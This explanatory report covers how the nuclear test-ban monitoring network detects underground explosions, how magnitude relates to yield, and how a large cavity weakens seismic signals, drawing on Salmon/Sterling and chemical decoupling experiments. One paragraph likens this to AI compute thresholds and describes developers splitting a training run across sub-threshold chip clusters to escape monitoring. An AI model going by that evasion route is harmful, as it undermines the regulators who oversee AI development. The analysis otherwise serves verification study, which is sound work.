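# Low-yield and cavity-decoupled nuclear tests, and split AI training, as limits of remote monitoring

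## What a test ban forbids and how underground explosions are detected

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) is an international agreement that forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, of any size. It opened for signature in 1996 and has not yet entered into force. A global sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), already operates to check that states keep to it, and for explosions of the size that the nuclear powers used to test there is little doubt that it works. Very small explosions are another matter. An explosion deep in rock reaches distant instruments mostly as seismic waves, a smaller explosion makes weaker waves, and at some point the waves disappear into the ordinary motion of the ground. So the ban covers explosions that the network may miss. The head of the treaty's organisation in Vienna, Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd,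 Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, put the limit for the IMS at a yield of about 500 tonnes, some 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. (Yield is the energy an explosion releases, in tons or kilotons of TNT equivalent; a kiloton, or kt, is a thousand tons.)

### The treaty and its network

The treaty's first article, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), forbids a state that joins from setting off a nuclear explosion, to test a weapon or for any other purpose, and requires it to prevent anyone else from doing so in places it controls. The article sets no minimum yield, but governments have disagreed about whether it covers experiments that release very little nuclear energy.

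The treaty's rule for entry into force is unusually demanding. According to the CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*, it takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on an annexed list have ratified it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* names nine whose ratifications are still needed: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications on 24 September 2026. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

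That restraint has come under strain. President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. In October 2025 he announced an order to start testing American weapons "on an equal basis", but the United States had not begun by late September 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race.

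The monitoring network is running, but the treaty's on-site inspections, in which a team would search the ground around a suspicious event, cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Floyd pointed out that the mechanisms that could deal with explosions below 500 tonnes are among those unavailable until then.

When complete, the IMS will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and in February 2026 307 of these 337 facilities held certification. The CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes four kinds of station:

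- 170 seismic stations measure movements of the ground. Fifty of them form the primary network and send data continuously; the other 120 are auxiliary and supply data on request.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans.
- 60 infrasound stations record sound in the air at frequencies too low for people to hear.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles or gases.

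This combination is extremely sensitive to explosions that are not underground. In the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a US expert committee judged that the particle samplers would very likely detect an atmospheric explosion of less than one ton in most places on Earth. Most of that sensitivity is lost underground, because rock blocks the flash, muffles the sound and holds back much or all of the radioactive debris. Some gas may still seep out over days or even months, but the wind then has to carry it past a sampler. Seismic waves leave the site at once and in every direction, so detecting underground explosions relies mainly on seismology. A government that wanted to test in secret would probably do it underground, since rock hides so much of the other evidence.

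### From the rock to the station

Specialists call an explosion in close contact with hard rock a coupled explosion. The shock wave crushes the rock nearby and weakens as it spreads. Once it is too weak to do lasting damage, it travels on as an elastic wave, in which the rock moves and springs back.

Some of this motion travels along the Earth's surface as surface waves. The rest passes through the interior as body waves, which come in two types. P-waves push and pull the rock in the direction of travel. They are the fastest seismic waves, so they arrive first. S-waves shear the rock sideways and move at about 60 percent of that speed. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so it produces P-waves efficiently. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S-waves and surface waves. Seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes mainly by this difference.

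A station's recording depends heavily on its distance from the source. Seismologists call a recording regional if the station lies within about 1,600 km of the source, and teleseismic if it lies farther away. Teleseismic waves travel through the deep Earth and lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km, so a country can monitor a large rival from outside the rival's borders. Most monitoring relied on these waves until the 1990s. Regional waves travel through the crust and the uppermost mantle, where the geology is most varied. They are harder to interpret, but they reveal much smaller events.

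Recordings of Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, show how much closer stations add. The Soviet Union carried out 340 underground tests there between 1961 and 1989, and Western seismologists documented most of them at the time from teleseismic signals. After the Soviet Union broke up, regional recordings from Central Asia became available, and researchers used them to find 26 more explosions that distant stations had missed, most of them below a kiloton. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) cites this as evidence for the value of regional waves.

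The ground is never quite still, so a signal has to stand out from background noise. Many IMS stations therefore use an array of 5 to 30 sensors spread over several square kilometres. A passing wave reaches the sensors in a predictable sequence while much of the noise does not, so analysts can line up the recordings and add them to strengthen the signal relative to the noise. The sequence of arrivals also gives the direction of the source.

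The large number of genuine signals is another difficulty. About 21 seismic events above magnitude 4 occur worldwide each day, and the number rises roughly tenfold for each unit the magnitude threshold is lowered. A good station may pick up hundreds of signals a day, many from local sources of no interest. Analysts have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, a step called association. In the network's early years, 40 percent or more of each day's detections could not be matched to an event, typically because the source was too small to register at three stations.

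Detection usually requires at least three stations because, in this field, it includes knowing roughly where the event happened. A computer searches for the latitude, longitude, depth and starting time that best fit the arrival times. One station can give a rough distance and direction, but analysts typically need three or more to calculate how large the error might be. The result is an area on the map, often an ellipse, that probably contains the event. Monitoring specialists aim to keep that area below 1,000 square kilometres, the largest that the treaty would allow an inspection team to search.

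### Detection and identification

After an event has been detected and located, analysts still have to identify it as an explosion, an earthquake or something else. Identification can require a stronger signal than detection does, and some disagreement about what the network "can see" comes from confusing the two.

Location alone settles many cases. Nobody digs a test shaft 10 km deep, so analysts can discard any event they confidently place below that depth. A shallow event in a region without earthquakes, such as most of Russia, attracts attention immediately.

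For the larger events that remain, the traditional method compares surface waves with body waves. A shallow earthquake typically produces surface waves 6 to 8 times larger than those of an explosion with equally strong body waves. But below about magnitude 4, roughly the range of explosions of a kiloton or less, surface waves are usually too faint to measure at a distance.

Identifying smaller events requires regional stations and a different measure, the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at high frequencies. This ratio is usually higher for explosions than for earthquakes, but the rock along the way alters it. In parts of the Middle East, for example, S-waves fade faster than P-waves, so an earthquake can resemble an explosion, and identifying an event takes a stronger signal than detecting it. Analysts correct for this by comparing the new event with earlier earthquakes and explosions from the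 same area, if they have good recordings of them. On 31 December 1992, an event of about magnitude 2.5 occurred near the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. Seismologists took several months to identify it as a very small earthquake.

The gap between detecting an event and identifying it depends on the method. The National Academy of Sciences put it at about half a magnitude unit for teleseismic signals. For regional signals there may be no gap, because when three stations detect an event, at least one of them has probably recorded it clearly enough for the P-to-S comparison. At a well-studied former test site, a single good station can sometimes identify an event too small for the network to locate in the usual way.

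Even with better stations, seismology cannot distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical explosive fired as a single, deeply buried charge, because the two produce the same kind of seismic waves. Most mine blasts look different, since miners break rock with many small charges fired in quick succession. For a single-charge explosion, seismic data can establish only that it was an explosion. Showing that it was nuclear takes radioactive traces or, for very low yields, possibly an on-site inspection. The treaty also leaves governments to decide whether a state has tested. The data centre in Vienna only reports events and can screen out those that look natural.

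### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists express the strength of the body waves as a magnitude, written *mb*. The scale is logarithmic, so one unit means a factor of ten in the amplitude of the waves. For small coupled explosions in hard rock, where the surrounding region transmits seismic waves well, the National Research Council used the relation

mb = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kt).

The constant is 4.05 instead of 4.45 in regions that transmit seismic waves poorly, such as Iran and much of Turkey. North Korea, most of Russia and large parts of China transmit them well, so 4.45 applies there.

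The logarithm of 1 is zero, so an explosion of 1 kt has a magnitude of 4.45 in a good region and 4.05 in a poor one. For 0.1 kt, or 100 tons, the logarithm is −1, and the magnitudes drop to 3.45 and 3.05. A monitor has to estimate the yield from the magnitude, and the result depends a good deal on the geology. A magnitude of 3.45 implies 100 tons in North Korea but about 250 tons in Iran.

The relation is approximate, and its slope below magnitude 4 was the committee's choice. In past tests above about 1 kt, magnitude rose more slowly, as 0.75 times the logarithm of yield, largely because testers buried bigger devices deeper, where they produce seismic waves less efficiently. The committee did not extend that pattern below magnitude 4 because a small test would probably not follow the same rule for depth. With the factor of 0.75, magnitude 3.45 in a good region would imply only about 46 tons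 instead of 100, so the committee's choice avoided overstating the network's sensitivity.

The material around the explosion can further change the yield needed to reach a given magnitude. An explosion in soft rock may need ten or more times the yield, whereas in water or clay a tenth or less may be enough. A large underground cavity also weakens the signal, an effect called decoupling.

All this affects the detection threshold, which is central to most arguments about verification. The threshold is the smallest event that a given network will detect with a stated probability, usually 90 percent, at enough stations to locate it. A threshold means little unless the network and region are specified. In 2007 the IMS primary stations had a threshold of magnitude 3.8 for the world as a whole, but 3.4 for Europe, Asia and North Africa. The network still detects some events somewhat below its threshold,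 depending partly on how noisy the ground is at the time, so a state planning a secret test could not assume that a test below the threshold would go undetected.

The absence of a seismic signal can also be informative. In May 1998 India announced that it had carried out two tests of less than a kiloton on the 13th, two days after a larger one. Regional stations that had recorded a strong signal from the first explosion detected nothing at the stated time. Seismologists could not rule out the tests, but they could say that any signal was at least 500 times smaller than that of 11 May.

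Regulators of artificial intelligence may face a similar problem. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP. A compute threshold is a limit, in FLOP, chips or memory, above which a developer must declare a run or a cluster of chips, accept monitoring or stop. Regulators choose this threshold, whereas noise and geology largely determine the seismic one, but activity below either can escape monitoring. A developer might use split training, dividing one large run among several groups of chips that are each below the limit. The monitor would then need other evidence of the run, as it does for a small explosion.

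## How a large cavity weakens the seismic signal

An underground explosion normally makes strong seismic waves because it crushes and cracks the rock around it. If the device explodes in a large air-filled cavity, the pressure on the cavity wall can be low enough for the rock to spring back, and the seismic waves are much weaker. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out this idea in early 1959, while American, British and Soviet diplomats were negotiating a test ban in Geneva. Latter, LeLevier, Martinelli and McMillan described it that March in a RAND report, *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, and published a short article under the same title in 1961.

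### The first estimates

A panel of US government scientific advisers, including Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe, examined the idea on 5 and 6 March 1959. Berkner, the panel's chairman, reported in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (1959) that a suitable cavity could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of ten or more. Preliminary theory suggested a factor of about 700 relative to Rainier, a 1.7 kt test in Nevada tuff, a soft volcanic rock.

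The panel calculated that if the network then under discussion could detect a coupled explosion of 5 kt, decoupling by a factor of 700 would hide one of 3,500 kt. But it recognized that the size and cost of the cavity would make this very difficult. It estimated that a cavity of a million cubic metres would be enough for only about 7 kt. At that rate, 3,500 kt would need half a cubic kilometre, a sphere about 1 km across.

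The estimates soon came down. Latter's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (1960) gave a factor of about 300 for a cavity in salt compared with a coupled explosion in tuff. Herbst, Werth and Springer calculated about the same in *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* (1961). In experiments with chemical explosives, however, a cavity in salt weakened the signal by a factor of only about 120 compared with a coupled explosion in the same salt. Latter attributed most of the difference to the rock used for comparison, because a coupled explosion in salt makes a signal two or three times weaker than one in tuff. A decoupling factor therefore means little unless the comparison rock is also stated. Most later assessments use a factor of about 70, which comes from a small American nuclear test in salt in 1966.

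### What the cavity changes

In a coupled explosion, the rock nearest the device turns to vapour. Farther out, the shock wave melts rock, then crushes it, then only cracks it. These changes are permanent. Beyond a distance called the elastic radius, the rock springs back. Terhune, Snell and Rodean calculated an elastic radius of 80 to 85 m for 1 kt in granite in *Enhanced Coupling and Decoupling of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1979).

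The elastic radius largely determines how strong the distant signal will be. Murphy and Barker (1995), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Seismic Characteristics of Cavity Decoupled Nuclear*, and chemical explosions, give the approximate rule for low-frequency waves:

signal amplitude ∝ (pressure at the elastic radius) × (elastic radius)³.

In a large cavity, most of the energy heats the air instead of damaging rock. For a 1 kt explosion, the gas pressure may rise by as much as 100 atmospheres. A strong shock also weakens faster in air, where each doubling of the distance cuts its pressure to about an eighth, compared with about a quarter in rock. The elastic radius, the distance at which the pressure drops to a level the rock can withstand, therefore shrinks to roughly the radius of the cavity.

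If the elastic radius falls from 80 m to 20 m, its cube becomes 64 times smaller, so with the same pressure at the boundary, the signal would weaken by roughly that factor. Terhune and colleagues' more detailed calculation for granite gave a signal 2 to 3 percent as strong as that from a coupled explosion, a reduction by a factor of about 33 to 50.

A small cavity may instead strengthen the signal. In the same calculations, a 1 kt explosion in a cavity with a radius of 1.8 m produced a signal 47 percent stronger than an explosion with almost no space around it. One reason is that less energy went into vaporising and melting rock, leaving more for the seismic waves. The available data from Nevada were not good enough to confirm or refute this.

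### Full decoupling and the Latter criterion

An explosion is fully decoupled when the surrounding rock stays elastic everywhere. The gas pressure still pushes the cavity wall outward a little, which produces a seismic signal. Making the cavity larger than full decoupling requires does not weaken this signal further.

Two effects of a larger cavity cancel out. The first is that the same energy fills a larger volume, so the steady gas pressure P falls in proportion to the cube of the cavity's radius R. The second is that a given pressure on a larger wall displaces more rock, and this displacement grows with the cube of the radius. Stevens, Rimer and colleagues (2003), in *Analysis and Simulation of Cavity-Decoupled Chemical Explosions*, give the two relations from which this follows. With W for the yield, they amount to

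P ∝ W / R³ and signal ∝ P × R³, so signal ∝ W.

The cavity's radius does not affect the strength of the seismic signal, because doubling the radius cuts the pressure to an eighth but makes the wall eight times as effective at turning pressure into a signal. This result, which Berkner's panel had already reached in 1959, holds only for the low-frequency part of the signal and only if the rock stays elastic.

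The usual test for full decoupling is the Latter criterion. It limits the steady gas pressure on the cavity wall to half the pressure that the weight of the overlying rock exerts at that depth:

P ≤ ½ρgh,

where ρ is the average density of the rock, g the acceleration due to gravity and h the depth. The weight of the overlying rock squeezes the rock around the cavity, while the gas pushes outward and stretches the wall, much as air stretches a balloon. Rock withstands squeezing well and stretching badly. If the gas pressure is too high, cracks open and the wall no longer responds elastically.

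The factor of one half comes from Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960), who considered several ways the cavity wall could fail in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions*. Intact rock would avoid stretching as long as the average gas pressure stayed below three times the pressure of the overlying rock. In rock that was already cracked, gas could enter and widen the cracks, so the limit was the overlying pressure itself. The strictest limit came from the first instant, when the shock hits the wall and briefly produces a pressure far above the steady level. In the RAND calculation, keeping salt elastic even then, at a depth of about a kilometre, required 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton, which corresponds to a steady pressure of half the overlying pressure. The criterion is therefore a practical rule derived for particular conditions, and specialists disagree about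 how strict it should be. Stevens and colleagues note that Patterson set the limit at the full overlying pressure, twice Latter's value.

If the explosion is too large for its cavity, some rock deforms permanently and the decoupling is only partial. Specialists call such an explosion overdriven. They suspected at first that decoupling would fail altogether, but after the chemical tests in salt, Latter reported that the decoupling factor fell only gradually. However, these tests were at a shallower depth, where the salt probably failed by cracking. At greater depth it could also flow plastically, changing shape permanently without breaking. In the 1960 RAND calculation, a gas pressure five times the overlying pressure might reduce the decoupling factor to about a third or about an eighth of its full value, depending on which of two approximations to the strength of salt was used.

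The National Research Council later reached a less favourable conclusion from the few nuclear tests. It found that in salt the decoupling factor drops steeply when the pressure rises from two to four times the Latter limit. It also judged that computer models had overestimated the factor for partially decoupled explosions in every case. A larger yield than planned therefore strengthens the signal both directly and by reducing the decoupling factor. If the yield is twice what was planned and the factor falls by half, the signal becomes four times as strong.

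### Cavity size and yield

At a given depth, the Latter criterion sets the maximum energy per cubic metre of cavity. The required volume is therefore proportional to the yield, and the radius is proportional to the cube root of the yield. If a 1 kt explosion needs a spherical cavity with a radius of 25 m (about 65,000 cubic metres), a 10 kt explosion needs one with a radius of 54 m (about 650,000 cubic metres). Experts generally regard decoupling as impractical above 10 kt.

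The starting figure for the cavity radius needed at 1 kt is itself in dispute. Leith (2001), in *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, used radii of 25 m for salt and 20 m for granite, both at a depth of 828 m. These came from a 1988 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. A sphere with a radius of 25 m has almost twice the volume of one with a radius of 20 m, so accepting the smaller figure makes decoupling in hard rock look considerably easier.

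The figure for granite has weak support because the known decoupled nuclear explosions took place in salt or soft rock, so researchers have had to rely on calculations and small chemical explosions. Leith acknowledged that the seismologist Lynn Sykes considered the granite radius poorly determined. The National Research Council preferred 25 m for both materials, citing later work by Murphy that found almost the same radius for each. In its view, the construction difficulties that Leith expected above 1 kt in hard rock would then begin at about 0.5 kt.

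Comparing published radii can also mislead because the experiments took place at different depths. A shallow cavity has less rock above it, so the permitted gas pressure is lower and the cavity has to be larger. Murphy and colleagues (1997), in *Seismic characteristics of cavity decoupled explosions in limestone*, found that chemical explosions at a depth of 290 m were essentially fully decoupled in cavities with radii above the equivalent of about 27 m for 1 kt. If the radius varies with the inverse cube root of depth, as the Latter criterion implies, this becomes about 19 m at Leith's reference depth. That gives some support to the smaller figure, although a chemical explosion loads the cavity wall somewhat differently from a nuclear one.

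The required cavity size depends as much on the choice of criterion as on the choice of rock. Patterson's limit allows twice the pressure and therefore half the volume, which by itself would reduce a radius of 25 m to about 20 m.

Researchers also disagree about whether a 25 m cavity achieves the maximum possible decoupling. Glenn and Goldstein (1994), in *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt*, calculated that the factor might reach nearly 200, but only in cavities with a radius of more than 40 m for 1 kt. At half that radius, they expected about a quarter of the effect. Denny and Goodman re-examined the 1966 test in detail and found that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor much above 70. The value of 70 is better supported as a working figure, because the higher figures come from simulations and no nuclear test has reached them.

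### What a factor of 70 does to the magnitude

Dividing the amplitude of the waves by 70 subtracts a fixed amount from the magnitude:

log₁₀(70) = 1.85.

Full decoupling would lower the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion from 4.45 to 2.60 in a region that transmits seismic waves well, and from 4.05 to 2.20 in one that transmits them poorly. Both reduced magnitudes are well below 3.4, the lower of the IMS thresholds for 2007, so detection would depend on closer or more sensitive stations.

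Dividing the actual yield by the same factor of 70 gives the yield that the signal would suggest, so a fully decoupled explosion of 1 kt (1,000 tons) would look like a coupled explosion of about 14 tons. This assumes that amplitude is proportional to yield, which Latter, Martinelli and Teller (1959) found to be approximately true and explained with a simple model in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions*.

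A 10 kt explosion in a large cavity has an apparent yield of about 140 tons, but its expected magnitude depends on the relation used to convert yield to magnitude. Murphy and Barker used the factor of 0.75 from past tests and obtained 3.35. The National Research Council's relation for small coupled explosions gives 3.6 for 140 tons. The choice of relation therefore determines whether the expected magnitude exceeds a threshold of 3.4.

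Analysts would also have to distinguish a decoupled test from industrial blasts. A chemical explosion produces seismic waves about twice as efficiently as a nuclear explosion of equal yield. Murphy and Barker therefore estimated that about 7 tons of chemical explosive, buried and fired as a single charge, would match the signal of a fully decoupled 1 kt test. A typical mine blast, which uses many small charges, would need 70 to 100 tons to match it. Mine blasts of that size are common, but large single buried charges appear to be rare.

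### Why the effect weakens at high frequencies

The factor of 70 applies at low frequencies. Seismic waves contain a range of frequencies, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. An explosion's signal stays roughly level from low frequencies up to the corner frequency and declines above it. A larger source has a lower corner frequency. In a coupled explosion, the source is effectively the whole region out to the elastic radius, while in a decoupled one it is close to the size of the cavity. The decoupled signal is much weaker at low frequencies, but because its source is smaller, it stays level up to a higher frequency.

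Murphy and Barker modelled the coupled and decoupled signals from a 10 kt explosion in salt. The coupled signal was level up to a corner frequency of about 2 Hz, and the decoupled signal up to one of 12.5 Hz. Below 2 Hz, the coupled signal was about 70 times stronger. Above 2 Hz, it declined and the difference narrowed. Near 10 Hz, the decoupling factor was only about 15, which would reduce the magnitude by 1.18 units instead of 1.85.

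Smaller explosions have higher corner frequencies, so decoupling remains effective at higher frequencies and monitors gain less from using high-frequency signals. For a 1 kt explosion, the decoupling factor drops to 30 at about 15 Hz and to 10 at about 25 Hz.

High-frequency waves fade quickly with distance, which limits their use in detecting decoupled tests. In 1959, Berkner's panel expected stations more than 2,000 km away to receive little above 1 Hz, but thought that stations 170 km apart could use waves of about 10 Hz. Using those waves would have reduced the panel's theoretical decoupling factor for a 1 kt explosion from 700 to 350. Modern regional stations often record frequencies up to 20 Hz in areas that transmit seismic waves well, so a decoupled test may be less well concealed there. Even where the cavity weakens the signal fully, stations may detect a decoupled 1 kt test if they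 can detect a coupled explosion of 14 tons.

Murphy and Barker checked the simple model against two American tests in Mississippi. Salmon was a coupled explosion of 5.3 kt, and Sterling was a later explosion of 0.38 kt in the cavity Salmon had left. They used the model and a recording of Sterling made 16 km away to calculate Salmon's signal at the same station. The calculated signal closely matched the actual recording of Salmon in strength, shape and mix of frequencies.

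The model simplifies what happens inside a cavity by treating the pressure on the wall as a single sudden rise to a steady level. In more detailed simulations, the first shock produces a sharp pressure spike and then bounces through the air in the cavity, which adds high-frequency energy. If the spike deforms the rock permanently, it changes the low-frequency signal too. Murphy and Barker therefore advised caution in applying the model to yields, cavities or frequencies beyond those already tested.

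Decoupling makes an explosion's seismic signal look like that of a smaller explosion, but it does not make the signal look like an earthquake's. The main difficulty in identifying the explosion is that the signal may be too weak for analysts to measure its features.

### Salt and hard rock

Most research on decoupling concerns salt, partly because the clearest nuclear data come from it. Thick salt can be fairly uniform and free of cracks. It is strong under a sudden load but flows slowly under a lasting one, which lets cracks close again. Energy companies have made thousands of storage caverns in salt, which shows that very large underground spaces can be built.

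Despite these properties, not every salt cavern is suitable for decoupling. The slow flow that seals cracks can also close the cavern. The Soviet Union made 15 cavities with nuclear explosions near Astrakhan in the 1980s, and most, perhaps all, closed completely within several years. Many commercial caverns contain brine, and an explosion in brine would be well coupled. According to the National Research Council, no country is known to have carried out a decoupled nuclear explosion in a cavity that miners had excavated in salt. North Korea has no known salt deposits, and the main Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites lack thick ones. Earthquakes are usually rare where thick salt occurs, so even a small seismic event there attracts attention.

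Hard rock such as granite is far more widespread than salt, but joints and faults run through it on scales from metres to kilometres. The rock around a cavity can be weaker than a small laboratory sample because whole blocks can slip along these breaks. Standard computer models treat rock as continuous, so they represent this slipping poorly. Cracks in hard rock also do not heal, which gives radioactive gas more chance to escape. The largest existing cavities in hard rock are much smaller than those in salt, which is easier and cheaper to excavate.

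The decoupling factor is probably lower in hard rock. Chemical explosions there have given factors of about 20 to 40, though specialists are unsure how to convert these to values for nuclear explosions. The National Research Council suggested that monitors assume a maximum of 40. At that factor, a 1 kt explosion would look like one of 25 tons, compared with 14 tons at a factor of 70, and its magnitude would fall by 1.60 instead of 1.85.

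## What the decoupling experiments measured

Sterling, a 0.38 kt American test in 1966, is the only known nuclear explosion that came close to full decoupling, and it is the source of the usual decoupling factor of about 70. A much larger Soviet test in 1976 was less well decoupled, and a few other nuclear explosions took place in cavities that were small or full of water. Nearly all the remaining evidence comes from chemical explosions of 10 tons or less. The National Research Council was surprised that the evidence was so limited, since decoupling had been one of the main objections to a test ban for 50 years. Before 1996, the United States gave nuclear experiments on decoupling little priority or money except at very small yields.

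| Experiment | Explosions in the cavity | Surroundings | Effect on the seismic signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, United States, about 1959–60 | chemical | salt | about 70 to 120 times weaker |
| Kirghizia, Soviet Union, 1960 | chemical, 0.1 to 6 tons | limestone | about 25 times weaker |
| Sterling, Mississippi, 1966 | nuclear, 0.38 kt | salt | about 70 times weaker |
| Azgir, Kazakhstan, 1976 | nuclear, 8 to 10 kt | salt | about 12 to 20 times weaker |
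| Azgir, Kazakhstan, 1975–79 | nuclear, 0.01 to 0.5 kt | water-filled cavity in salt | no weaker |
| Mill Yard, Nevada, 1985 | nuclear, very small | soft rock | uncertain |
| Misty Echo, Nevada, before 1993 | nuclear | small cavity | about twice as strong |
| Älvdalen, Sweden, 1987–2002 | chemical, 2.5 to 10 tons | rock chambers open to tunnels | weaker, but no factor derived |

### Chemical explosions in salt and limestone

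The first measurements came from Cowboy, a series of chemical explosions in salt in the United States. Published accounts date it to 1959, 1960 or 1961. Latter was discussing results from salt in 1960, so the 1961 date probably comes from that year's publications rather than from the explosions.

Analysts also disagree about what Cowboy showed. Latter's factor of about 120 for chemical explosions in salt dates from this period. Murphy, Kitov and colleagues (1996), in *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities*, put the factor for the fully decoupled Cowboy shots at about 70. Adushkin, Kitov and Sultanov (1992), in *Experimental Results of USSR Nuclear Explosion Decoupling Measurements*, concluded that neither the early American nor the early Soviet chemical tests had achieved full decoupling, and described the two series together as showing a reduction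 by a factor of 20 or more close to the explosions.

In the Soviet series, scientists set off 22 charges in the summer of 1960 in a uranium mine in Kirghizia, now Kyrgyzstan. The charges were 0.1, 1 or 6 tons, and the scientists fired them in hard limestone about 290 m below the surface. Ten were coupled to the rock. The other 12 hung in excavated chambers, three spherical (with radii between 1.8 and 4.9 m) and two elongated. Instruments in the mine, 10 to 250 m from the charges, recorded how the rock moved.

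The measured decoupling factor depends on how analysts compare the recordings. The largest ground displacement from a 1-ton charge in one chamber was about a tenth of that from a coupled charge of the same size, but the two peaks had different frequencies. When Murphy and colleagues compared the recordings frequency by frequency, the factor reached a maximum of about 25. They had earlier estimated 50, but halved it after finding a calibration error. The revised figure is still uncertain because it compares four recordings of coupled explosions with a single recording of the decoupled one.

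The evidence for full decoupling is better for the Kirghizian explosions. Relative to its charge, the largest spherical chamber was about four times as wide as the smallest, yet the displacement per ton from charges in the centre stayed within about 25 percent of the average, as theory predicts for full decoupling. If these explosions were fully decoupled, a decoupling factor of about 25 was the highest that chemical explosives could reach in this limestone at that depth. Another charge, close to a chamber wall, gave a factor of only about 10.

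Murphy and colleagues also found that the elongated chambers weakened the peak motion about as much as a sphere of equal volume. Kitov, a co-author of that study, later gave a lower figure in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), which put the decoupling factor for chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities at around 5 to 10. The 1996 comparison used only peak displacements, which are a poor guide to the absolute factor, so monitors have little firm evidence on the effect of cavity shape.

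A nuclear explosion might decouple better than a chemical one in the same chamber. Murphy and colleagues' computer model gave a decoupling factor of about 25 for the chemical explosion, which agreed with the measurement, and 50 to 60 for a nuclear explosion of equal yield. But the model used the strength of limestone from a different site and predicted faster ground motion than the instruments recorded, which suggests its rock was too strong. The estimate of 50 to 60 is therefore less certain than the measured 25.

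Other chemical explosions in hard rock have given similar results. The National Research Council's range of 20 to 40 comes from charges of between a few pounds and about 10 tons. Murphy and colleagues cited preliminary results from a limestone mine in New Mexico, where the factor ranged from about 10 to 70 for explosions comparable to the 1-ton Kirghizian one. Those chambers were not sealed and gas escaped into the mine, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a closed cavity. The council's suggested maximum of 40 is higher than the factor the Kirghizian charges achieved, but lower than the model predicts.

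### What seven Swedish explosions added

Later experiments in Sweden concentrated on the signals that decoupled explosions produce at a distance. Seven chemical explosions took place at Älvdalen between 1987 and 2002, in chambers of 200 to 1,000 cubic metres. *Analysis of cavity-decoupled chemical explosions* (2002), by the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, compares the signals that seismic arrays in Norway and Sweden recorded.

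Three 10-ton charges in the larger chamber produced weaker signals than three 5-ton charges in the smaller chambers. At 5 Hz, the waves from a 5-ton explosion in a 300 cubic metre chamber were seven times larger than those from the weakest 10-ton explosion, and between 10 and 16 Hz they were 3 to 3.5 times larger. The 5-ton charges damaged the smaller chambers so badly that they went out of use, while the larger chamber suffered only surface scratches. The arrays detected a 2.5-ton charge in the larger chamber only above 8 Hz.

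NORSAR also compared these signals with those from explosions of old ammunition at ground level, about 15 km away. For each event it divided the energy of the P-waves at 8 to 14 Hz by their energy at 3 to 8 Hz. The ratio was about ten times higher for the cavity explosions, which suggests that unusually little low-frequency energy might help analysts recognise a decoupled explosion. But all the chambers were open to their access tunnels, and NORSAR did not know whether a sealed cavity would produce the same pattern. The comparison also included no coupled underground explosion, so NORSAR derived no decoupling factor and left open whether even the 10-ton explosions had been fully decoupled.

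### Salmon and Sterling

The American nuclear experiment consisted of two explosions in a Mississippi salt dome, a large bulb of salt that has risen through the rock above it. The first, the 5.3 kt Salmon explosion, took place in 1964, 828 m below the surface, with the device in close contact with the salt. It left a cavity with a volume of 19,400 cubic metres and an average radius of 16.7 m, according to Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*. The second explosion, Sterling, took place in that cavity in 1966.

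Both explosions took place at the same spot, so their waves crossed the same rock to reach any given station, which removed one of the main sources of error in comparing them. After allowing for the difference in yield, analysts found that the cavity had reduced the signal by a factor of 72, with an uncertainty of about 8. Adushkin and colleagues report that no station beyond 240 km recorded Sterling.

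Sterling, the best-decoupled nuclear explosion on record, was slightly too large for its cavity. Sykes calculated that the steady gas pressure reached 1.8 times the Latter limit, or 0.9 times the pressure of the overlying rock. Denny and Goodman re-examined the explosion and found it almost fully decoupled, but the salt had behaved inelastically out to about 80 m, almost five times the cavity's radius. The simple assumption that everything beyond the cavity wall stays elastic therefore does not quite hold.

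Sterling showed that a 380-ton explosion can look like a coupled explosion of about 5 tons. This result is often stretched into a claim that a 70 kt test can look like a 1 kt test and so escape the IMS. The National Research Council called that claim doubly false. Sterling's decoupling factor would apply to 70 kt only in a proportionally larger cavity. At Sterling's depth and ratio of yield to volume, the cavity would need to be about 3.6 million cubic metres, or a sphere some 190 m across. The largest cavity ever used for a decoupled nuclear test had about one-seventeenth of that volume and would decouple 70 kt only partially.

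The other error concerns detection. Even if someone could fully decouple a 70 kt explosion, its seismic signal would be about as large as that of a coupled 1 kt explosion. That is well above the IMS thresholds, so the network would detect it with high confidence.

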